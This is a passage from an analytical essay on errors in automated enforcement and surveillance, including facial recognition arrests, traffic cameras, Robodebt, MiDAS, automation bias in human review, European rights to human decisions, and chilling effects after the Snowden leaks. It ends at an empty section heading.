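American police more often use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a still from security footage with a large database of photographs. Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching the still to any given photograph. A search of 10 million driving-licence photographs would return about ten innocent lookalikes and at most one culprit. If the culprit has no photograph in the database, every match is wrong. Errors are more likely when the image is blurred.

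*Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Robert Williams spent about 30 hours in custody in Detroit in January 2020 because software linked an old licence photograph to footage of a watch theft. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023. Prosecutors dropped the charges in both cases within weeks, but people can lose a job or their reputation much sooner than that after an arrest.

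Eight is certainly too low, because the count leaves out innocent people who plead guilty or never learn about the match. No one knows how many arrests followed correct matches, either. The American cases show that the method can fail badly, but not how often it does.

### Missing context

A machine can also record exactly what happened and still accuse someone wrongly, if the rule has an exception that the machine cannot detect. Greek traffic cameras are an unusually well-documented example. By 22 July 2026, police had rejected 21,073 camera records before they became fines, for reasons given in NewsAuto's *«Σβήσανε» 21.073 κλήσεις από τις κάμερες* (2026).

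| Reason for rejection | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle near the stop line, but no provable breach | 7,039 | 33% |
| Emergency or state vehicle | 6,051 | 29% |
| Poor image, often at night | 4,732 | 22% |
| Police officer directing traffic, or another lawful exception to the signal | 1,958 | 9% |
| Several vehicles in the picture | 440 | 2% |
| Foreign, unregistered or unreadable number plate | 242 | 1% |
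| Number plate misread by the software | 107 | 0.5% |
| Driver avoiding a crash | 28 | 0.1% |
| Other | 476 | 2% |

In about 38% of these cases, the driver probably did what the camera recorded but had a good reason. Only 107 cases involved a misread number plate. Better image recognition would therefore leave many of the errors uncorrected. A list of ambulances and police cars would prevent some of them, but not those where a driver crossed the line to avoid a crash.

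The police had confirmed 4,127 violations by late July, so perhaps 16% of the checked records led to a fine. This rough figure is probably too high, because the rejections in the table seem to come from only some of the cameras. The table has no category for phones or seatbelts, and "other" is too small to hold the 1,300 phone and seatbelt flags in the leaked data.

Written language depends even more on context. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company removed millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted. He estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. If Meta removed two million items a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 daily mistakes, affecting at most about 0.2% of all content. Meta published this estimate while announcing looser rules, so it had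 a reason to emphasise its errors, but few other companies have given any figure.

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds of them were not a concern. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

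A precision of about one-third may be good enough if a counsellor spends five minutes on each alert and occasionally prevents a suicide. In Tennessee, however, police arrested a 13-year-old girl the same morning that her school's software flagged an offensive joke about killing people. She had made it in an online chat after classmates teased her about her appearance. Her family says in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Reading the rest of the conversation would have shown adults that she was joking. Companies that scan chatbot conversations also have difficulty distinguishing real threats from fiction or venting.

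### Human error rates

People also accuse others wrongly, and in some tasks they do so more often than machines. In a police line-up, the suspect stands among people the police know are innocent. Wells and colleagues (2020) combined studies of 6,734 line-ups shown to witnesses of real crimes. The witnesses picked the suspect 41% of the time and a person known to be innocent 24% of the time. More than a third of the witnesses who picked someone were therefore wrong, and the share is higher if any of the suspects they picked were innocent.

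Trained staff also struggle with unfamiliar faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. This error rate is not directly comparable with London's figures, because the officers had to judge deliberately chosen lookalikes, while most passers-by look nothing like anyone on a watchlist. But it suggests that replacing the software with officers holding photographs would not make identification more reliable.

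The closest figure for human error on phone and seatbelt offences comes from Queensland, where the revenue office rejected about 17% of the images that the contractor's reviewers had passed. Either the first reviewers made many mistakes or the two offices applied different standards. Nobody has a comparable figure for officers at the roadside. There is usually no record when an officer pulls a driver over by mistake and lets them go, so cameras, whose errors are published, look worse by comparison.

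In a fair test, traffic officers and software would judge the same sample of passing cars, and a careful panel would then decide who was right. The software would probably miss fewer offences, but the officers would probably make fewer mistakes about ambulances, hand signals and empty seats.

A machine's error can also spread further than a person's. An officer who misreads a sign may wrongly fine a few drivers that day, but the English fault affected cameras in 22 police force areas for years. But the cameras kept records, so officials could later search for the people affected, whereas there is no way to find everyone a forgetful witness has wrongly identified.

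### Unequal errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The best evidence of this comes from face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms. Many falsely matched people from some ethnic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. The differences varied greatly by developer and tended to be smallest in the most accurate algorithms.

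A more recent British test found a similar gap. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published its test of the software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. An innocent Black person was more than a hundred times as likely as an innocent white person to appear as a possible suspect. A stricter threshold reduces the gap but also gives detectives fewer leads.

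The evidence from London's live system is more ambiguous. Eight of the ten people it falsely flagged were Black. Even if 40% of passers-by had been Black, far more than their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. But the cause may be the watchlist rather than the software. If the watchlist contained many Black people, then Black passers-by had more photographs that could resemble them, and an algorithm equally accurate for all races would still have falsely flagged them more often. The force could check this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

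*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap and colleagues (2019), found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had copied the misjudgments of the people who labeled their training data, whose labels showed a similar bias.

A speed camera's radar has none of these biases, but equal error rates can still burden some people more than others, because correcting a mistake takes time, confidence and sometimes a lawyer.

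### How errors weaken deterrence

Deterrence depends on *p* − *q*, the gap between the guilty and the innocent person's chances of punishment, and not on precision. The gap can be large even when precision is low. In the opening example, a third of the flags were false, but offenders had a 99% chance of a flag and innocent drivers only 0.5%. If every flag led to a $300 fine, obeying the law would save a driver $295.50 on average. With only 10 offenders per million, nearly everyone fined would be innocent. That would be grossly unfair, but the saving would be the same, so the system would still deter people.

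Wrongful punishments weaken deterrence more when the system misses most offenders. Suppose a system fines 6% of offenders in each of two groups, but also fines 0.5% of innocent people in the first group and 5% in the second. If the fine is €350, obeying the law lowers a person's expected fine by €19.25 in the first group but only €3.50 in the second. Unequal error rates therefore give some people less reason to comply, as well as treating them unfairly.

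News of errors may also change what drivers believe their chances are. Drivers who read that Athens' cameras issue fines for empty seats may overestimate *q*, although police rejected many of the cameras' flags, while news of mass cancellations may lead others to underestimate *p*. None of the evidence from Greece, Ireland or England measures how such news changed people's driving.

Errors also reduce *p* directly when the authorities have to stop enforcing the law. After the English fault came to light, police cancelled cases whether or not the fault had affected them. More than 36,000 drivers had speed-awareness courses cancelled, according to GB News' *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error*. At least 13 courses were cancelled for every known wrong activation, so most of those drivers had probably been speeding. The cameras were still not back in normal use a year after ministers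 learned that the problem was national.

National Highways stopped sending the cameras' variable-limit data to the police in October 2025, but ministers did not disclose the fault until December. Lightwood told Parliament that they had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement and affect how people drove before a solution was ready. The delay may well have kept some drivers from speeding, but it also meant that people with wrongful fines and points did not know for two more months that they had grounds to challenge them.

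## Whether human review and appeals correct the errors

Human review catches many of a machine's mistakes when reviewers have access to the evidence and time to examine it. Appeals correct some of the rest, but only for people who realise the accusation is wrong and can find the records to prove it. Neither works well when the mistake is in the rule the machine applies, because reviewers usually apply the same rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme had staff, internal reviews, a tribunal and an ombudsman, but for more than four years it still demanded money that people didn't owe.

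### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may approve a false flag, or miss an offence because the machine didn't flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues found this bias in flight simulations in the 1990s. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

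The bias gets worse when disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An agency that lets staff approve a flag with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it should therefore expect more wrongful approvals. A study by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring a machine's recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones.

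But people also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed incorrect advice, the study's measure of automation bias, in 9.0% of cases, and the other did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. In a laboratory study covered by *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges in another study followed a pretrial risk score's recommendations 70% of the time.

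The rate at which people overrule a machine doesn't show whether they improve its decisions. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 flags, of which 100 are false, and two reviewers each reject 10% of the flags. A careful reviewer rejects exactly the 100 false ones, while a careless one rejects 100 at random, which removes about 10 false flags and lets about 90 offenders go.

Studies that do measure accuracy suggest that the average reviewer does not improve on the algorithm. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendation did better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The review also covers a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, so a skilled reviewer can improve accuracy.

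These experiments mostly concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't verify by looking at a file. Checking a photograph for a phone is much easier. The contractor's staff who check Queensland's camera images rejected about 95% of them, which shows little sign of blind deference. Human review is probably most useful for errors that a reviewer can see in a photograph and least useful for risk scores.

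### How long a reviewer has

A reviewer also needs enough time. The average is easy to calculate:

seconds per flag = reviewers on duty × working seconds per day ÷ flags per day

Queensland's contractor reviewed 2.7 million images in 2024, or about 7,400 a day. The number of reviewers isn't public. The table shows how many would have to be on duty every day for reviews of different lengths, if each spent six hours a day looking at images.

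| Time per flag | Reviewers needed for 7,400 flags a day |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | About 10 |
| 5 minutes | About 100 |
| 2 hours | About 2,500 |

A reviewer may need only thirty seconds to check a photograph of a driver's lap and perhaps five minutes to read a conversation that a chatbot's software has flagged as a threat, but could easily need two hours to reconstruct several years of someone's casual earnings. The same promise of "human review" can therefore require 240 times as much staff time per flag at one agency as at another. If an agency lowers its threshold and doubles the number of flags without hiring anyone, it halves the time reviewers have for each. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made a similar point about Gmail account bans, where reviewers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems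 with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Reviewers can become less attentive when a system is more accurate. A reviewer who finds that 24 of every 25 flags are false has good reason to check the next one closely. Only about one in 200 alerts from London's live facial recognition was false, so an officer could go weeks without seeing a mistake.

An agency can measure how attentive its reviewers are by adding flags it knows are false to their queue. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 planted errors, they are probably missing a similar share of comparable real ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known errors in reviewers' training, telling reviewers how confident the system is, and making sure that overruling the system doesn't hurt their careers. The last of these is hard to do in an office that judges staff by the number of cases they close.

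### Green's critique of oversight rules

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they often can't. The policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

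Green would shift the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Some legal scholars argue that human judgment is valuable even if it is no more accurate than a machine's. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), by Frank Pasquale, argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their side, be judged by a human, get an explanation and appeal. Pasquale draws on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, which a machine cannot be. This is a good argument for holding a hearing when someone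 disputes a serious accusation, but a much weaker one for having a reviewer glance at a file for thirty seconds without hearing from the accused.

A more practical objection is that institutional oversight can fail too, because officials can give a cabinet or parliament misleading evidence about an algorithm just as they can rubber-stamp its decisions. Green's proposal also takes time, and more people would die on the road if it delayed a system that would have prevented those deaths. But the demand for evidence seems right. An agency that defends its system by saying that people check every case should be able to report how many planted errors those reviewers catch.

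### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt checked whether welfare recipients had earned more than they reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had reported correctly, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

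Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and truthfully reports no income while on benefits. She then finds a job and earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. The software averages her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight across the whole year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, it calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She gets a demand for A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

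The department had good reason to expect such errors. In 2014, its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. Government lawyers advised in the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required a calculation for each fortnight. Both facts are in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the Royal Commission's findings.

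*Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that staff used to check a person's actual earnings before raising a debt, and that only 7% of mismatches with tax records led to one. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled on several Robodebt cases as a tribunal member, argues that the department reversed the burden of proof, because it had to prove each debt but in effect made recipients disprove it.

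Recipients faced a heavy burden because, unlike the department, they could not compel employers and banks to produce records. Some debts went back to 2010, and some employers had since closed or wouldn't cooperate. Austaxpolicy points out that until late 2016 the website of Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, advised people to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients didn't respond to the department. The software couldn't distinguish between people who might not have responded because they were guilty and those who were ill or confused by the letter.

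#### Adding a person did not fix it

After fierce public criticism, the minister responsible added a manual step in 2017 before the department could calculate a debt by averaging. Due-process advocates often ask for this kind of human review, but it left the averaging in place. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52–66% of its debt calculations. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 in the later phases, so 81% of the scheme's reviews came after the change.

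Some staff noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told supervisors in early 2016 that the process didn't collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. The following January she emailed the head of the department, who the Royal Commission found had failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor didn't show automation bias, but she had no power to change the method.

#### Why few people appealed

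A recipient who disagreed with a debt had to go through up to two internal reviews before reaching the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Carney thinks many people never asked for a review because they feared they had done something wrong and assumed Centrelink knew what it was doing. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability, disadvantage and distress kept some people from responding.

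People who challenged their Robodebt debts at a tribunal usually won. The Royal Commission counted 431 tribunal cases that rejected debts based on averaging and 114 that accepted the method, according to The Canberra Times, so the department lost 79% of them. Other sources count fewer rejections, perhaps because they use different criteria. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives 424, and an article by Carney for the University of Sydney (2023) gives 220.

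Each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, because the department cancelled or recalculated that person's debt and went on averaging everybody else's income. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. The department never appealed to the second tier, which would have ruled in public. The Federal Court later found that the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court to settle the law.

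The ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, should have been a stronger check, but concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation, and that another official had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for cabinet.

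The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its top legal adviser found aspects of it unlawful. In a class action settlement worth about A$1.2 billion, the government agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 debts, according to *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By then the scheme had driven some people to despair, and the Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide.

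The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier tribunal rulings, opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and generally not collecting a debt while someone disputes it. These reforms would make it harder to hide a faulty rule, but a department can still resist a ruling. In October 2024, the Department of Social Services announced that it would apply its own interpretation of the law, rather than a tribunal decision from that August, when reviewing debts affected by another method of allocating income, according to a postscript in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

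### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* reports that the agency charged more than 40,000 people, billed them about five times their original benefits, and was wrong in 93% of cases. That rate comes from an early review of part of the caseload. According to later figures in Robert Charette's IEEE Spectrum account, 85% of the fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those with some human involvement.

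Human involvement seems to have helped, though people may have handled different kinds of cases. But an agency should not make fraud findings if 44% of them are wrong. Michigan eventually paid $20 million in one lawsuit, according to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of disputes over algorithms.

People made many more of the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious breaches, and often demanded repayment of a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a risk model chose some applications for manual checks and treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The officials who did the checks weren't told why the model had given someone a high score, so they couldn't easily judge whether the reason was a good one.

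Dutch parents could appeal to a court, but for years the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh all-or-nothing repayment rule, so even a determined parent with a good lawyer could lose. The court changed course in October 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal mostly got the law right, but the department ignored its decisions.

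### What appeal rates can show

A system can make many errors and still draw few appeals, though officials sometimes cite a low number of appeals as evidence of accuracy. In the Robodebt case, the tribunal's 545 rulings on averaging amount to about one for every 860 debts that the government later refunded or cancelled.

The number of appeals depends on how easily wrongly punished people can appeal, as well as how many of them there are. Suppose two agencies each issue 100,000 penalties. One wrongly punishes 1,000 people and half of them appeal, which produces 500 appeals. The other wrongly punishes 20,000 people, twenty times as many, but makes appealing so difficult that only 2% of them try, which produces 400 appeals.

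Camera fines are small enough that it can make sense to pay one issued by mistake. English councils usually halve the charge for parking, bus-lane and similar offences if the driver pays promptly. Suppose a £70 charge falls to £35, and a driver who loses at the tribunal has to pay the full amount. A driver with a 50% chance of winning would pay £35 on average by appealing, the same as by paying promptly, and would also spend an evening preparing the case.

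In a typical year, well under 1% of these charges outside London reach the independent Traffic Penalty Tribunal. Drivers win roughly half of those appeals, partly because councils often decide not to contest them. Drivers with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this success rate doesn't show how many charges are wrong overall. The true error rate could be close to the tiny share of charges that drivers overturn, or many times higher. The best way to find out would be for independent reviewers to check a random sample of unchallenged charges.

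The EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user why, and whether it used automated means. All but the smallest online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide those complaints solely by automated means. Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, usually for free or a small fee, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

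According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed about 30% of the moderation decisions that users challenged through internal complaints. The dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. Neither figure is an error rate for all moderation decisions, because users who challenge a decision have a reason to think they will win. But the dispute bodies' reversals show that the platforms' own checks leave many mistakes uncorrected. The number of disputes is also very small compared with the millions of items that Meta alone was removing each day in late 2024.

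*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of how people think about challenging algorithms, treats appeals as a last line of defence because they put the burden on the individual. It also cites a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group, that governments have used the existence of appeals to resist reform. An agency could avoid this by treating every successful appeal as a sign of a possible fault in the system and looking for other people it affected.

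### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Police investigations and prosecutions come under a separate directive with a similar restriction.

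The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. If any human involvement exempts a decision, a company can avoid the rule by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them, which is the kind of rubber-stamping Green worries about. European regulators have advised that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 protected the drivers.

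The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as an automated decision if welfare officers almost always follow it, even though an officer signs the letter.

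A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that this information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Such an explanation would have made Robodebt's averaging obvious to anyone with irregular earnings.

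In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by turning the right it grants into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. It would keep the right to human intervention in contract cases, but companies would find it easier to automate the initial decision. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the regulation changes.

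Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations have to tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so having someone simply approve the system's output should not count as involvement. But the act relies heavily on people challenging decisions after they are made, and many of those wrongly accused by Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme never challenged theirs.

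## Whether people give up lawful conduct when machines watch

People seem to give up some lawful reading and searching when they learn that a government may be watching. In the best-known studies, interest in the most sensitive topics fell by about a tenth, though researchers disagree about how long this lasted. Most of the evidence comes from the 2013 exposure of American internet surveillance, well before AI systems could follow a conversation and judge what someone meant.

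### The same fear, acting on lawful conduct

Deterrence and chilling effects can come from the same fear. Software that scans messages for threats deters a man if it stops him from sending one, but it has a chilling effect if it also stops a novelist from lawfully asking how a poison works. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the usual legal account of chilling effects to a 1978 article by the free speech scholar Frederick Schauer. On this account, people who are sure that their conduct is lawful may still avoid it, because laws are vague, courts make mistakes and a legal defence is expensive even for someone who wins.

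In its simplest form, this theory uses the same numbers as deterrence. If an innocent person faces a chance *q* of a penalty *F*, they give up an activity worth *B* to them when:

*q* × *F* > *B*

Suppose reading an article about nerve gas is worth 50 cents to a curious person, and a mistaken police investigation would cost them $50,000. If they put the chance of an investigation at one in a million, the expected cost is 5 cents and they read the article. At one in 50,000, the expected cost is $1 and they don't. A terrorist or a student writing a thesis on chemical weapons would probably read it either way. A small threat can therefore put off many casual readers without stopping the few people it was meant for.

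False positives therefore do more than weaken deterrence. They also give innocent people a reason to avoid anything that resembles an offence.

### Why it is hard to measure

Nobody keeps a record of the searches that people decide against, so the obvious way to learn about them is to ask people. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used email, search engines or other technology at least "somewhat" since Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the government's surveillance programs. These answers are weak evidence that surveillance deters lawful conduct. People may misremember or want to seem principled, and someone who switched to encrypted email has changed their behaviour without giving up anything lawful.

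Records of what people read are better, but researchers still have to estimate what people would have read otherwise. If views of an article fall from 100 to 80 in a month when traffic to the whole site falls by 15%, we should have expected about 85 views. The unexplained fall, from 85 to 80, is about 6% rather than 20%.

Snowden's leaks made such estimates easier because the public learned of the surveillance on a particular date. On 6 June 2013, newspapers began reporting on PRISM, a program through which the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance had started years earlier, so a sudden change in behaviour after the reports would be a response to the news rather than to the surveillance itself.

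### Wikipedia and Google after June 2013

In a 2016 study, Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Penney compared the level and trend of views before and after the leaks, a method called interrupted time series analysis.

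| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in views, June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Down more than 30% | Yes |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | Down just under 25% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | Down 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and similar topics | Down 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | Down 2% | No |
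| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Yes |

Reading about terrorism fell by 26%, but traffic to the whole site fell by 15%, so the leaks probably explain at most about 10 or 11 percentage points of the fall. The comparison with articles on domestic security is weaker evidence than it seems, because reading of those fell by 19%, which is not very different, although that fall could be due to chance. But after a further statistical correction, the difference was much clearer, with falls of 25% for terrorism and 7% for domestic security.

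Another explanation is that readers had been unusually interested in terrorism that spring. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Views of the terrorism articles would probably have fallen from any resulting peak even without Snowden's leaks, and comparing them with views of articles about bridges cannot correct for that.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government or with a friend. After the Snowden leaks, searches for terms with a high risk of government trouble fell by roughly 10% relative to the rest. The same analysis found no effect when it was run as if the leaks had happened in June 2012,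 so the time of year is an unlikely cause.

Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend. Tucker's summary of an earlier version of the study, published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), gives "eating disorder" as an example of a personally sensitive term. In that version, American searches for government-sensitive terms fell by only about 5%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the method. Google publishes search volumes as an index from 0 to 100, not as counts, so nobody can work out how many searches people gave up.

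Some people may have switched to a more private search engine instead of dropping the topic. This probably explains little of the fall, because DuckDuckGo, one such engine, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that news of surveillance changed what people looked up, though they are not fully independent because they share a date and a list of government keywords. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney describes a later study with Danielle Citron that found a similar effect in Google and Wikipedia data after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. People who avoid searching about health questions may miss information they need.

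### Evidence that the effect is brief or small

The evidence that the Wikipedia effect lasted depends on excluding one article. With all 48 articles included, views dropped suddenly but then resumed their slow rise. Without the article on Hamas, views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by about 26,000 a month. Penney had a good reason to exclude it, since wars in Gaza sharply increased its readership in November 2012 and July 2014. But a finding of permanent harm is less convincing when it appears only after an article is excluded, and the data end little more than a year after the drop.

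Sören Preibusch studied American web use from May 2013 to January 2014 and concluded in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* that the public lost interest quickly. The share of people searching for "privacy" on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after Snowden's leaks. The birth of a British prince in July 2013 drew far more searches. Use of Tor, a system that hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10%, but only from the third to the fifth week after the leaks.

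These results conflict with Penney's less than they seem to. Preibusch measured whether people looked for information about privacy or took steps to protect it, while Penney measured whether they avoided reading about terrorism. Someone can decide not to look up "dirty bomb" without ever searching for "privacy" or installing Tor. Still, if most people stopped thinking about surveillance within weeks, it is harder to believe that surveillance kept affecting what they read for a year.

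A 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which Penney also discusses, found little evidence that people changed their behaviour when they risked having something embarrassing exposed online. But the participants had some choice over whether to accept that risk, and those who accepted it may have tended to conform anyway.

### Holding back unpopular opinions

Elizabeth Stoycheff tested how surveillance affects speech in an experiment with 255 American adults in January 2015. About half read a reminder that the NSA monitors people's online activities. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State and rated how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post. Stoycheff also asked what they thought of the airstrikes and what they believed most Americans thought.

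The reminder had no detectable effect on people's overall willingness to speak, and it didn't generally make people quieter when they thought they were in the minority. A difference appeared only when Stoycheff also considered whether people thought the surveillance was justified. Most participants supported or tolerated it. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, these participants spoke out less when they held a minority view and more when they agreed with the majority.

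This is weaker evidence than some headlines suggested. The result depends on a combination of three factors in a fairly small sample, the post was imaginary, and the experiment reminded participants of the NSA three times in one sitting, which few websites do. A larger study should state in advance that it will test this combination. If the result holds up, supporters of surveillance who say they have nothing to hide may be among the people surveillance most discourages from speaking.

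### Fear of punishment, loss of privacy or conformity

Penney now rejects Schauer's account as the main explanation. Most people don't know the law well or calculate the cost of breaking it, and Penney cites research that finds the effects of legal deterrence "modest to negligible". This objection is weaker for machines than for obscure statutes. Drivers slow down for speed cameras because they see the signs and receive the fines, and a machine that often punished innocent people could frighten others in the same way. But there was little sign that anyone was punished for reading Wikipedia, so fear of prosecution alone probably cannot explain the fall in 2013.

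The privacy scholar Daniel Solove offers a broader explanation. People may worry that a record of their reading will leak, embarrass them, expose them to fraud or lead the authorities to label them as deviant. His explanation fits the fall in personally sensitive searches outside the United States, since people don't expect to be arrested for looking up an eating disorder. It fits the American results less well, because searches there fell mainly for terms that might cause trouble with the government.

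Penney prefers to explain chilling as conformity, arguing that people who are unsure how to behave follow what they take to be the social norm. Sometimes they say nothing, but more often they say something more acceptable. They may not notice themselves doing this, according to *The Conforming Effect*, an earlier article that applies social psychology to surveillance. Stoycheff's result fits this explanation quite well, because the people who held back were those who accepted surveillance, and they presumably feared it less than its opponents did.

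The conformity theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any response to surveillance. Penney told Hendrix that people who identify with a hateful group may become more abusive under surveillance, because abuse is that group's norm. If silence, politeness and abuse all count as conformity, no result can refute the theory. Researchers could make it testable by recording what each person thinks their group approves of, then mentioning surveillance and checking whether the person's behaviour moves towards that norm.

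### When the machine understands what people write

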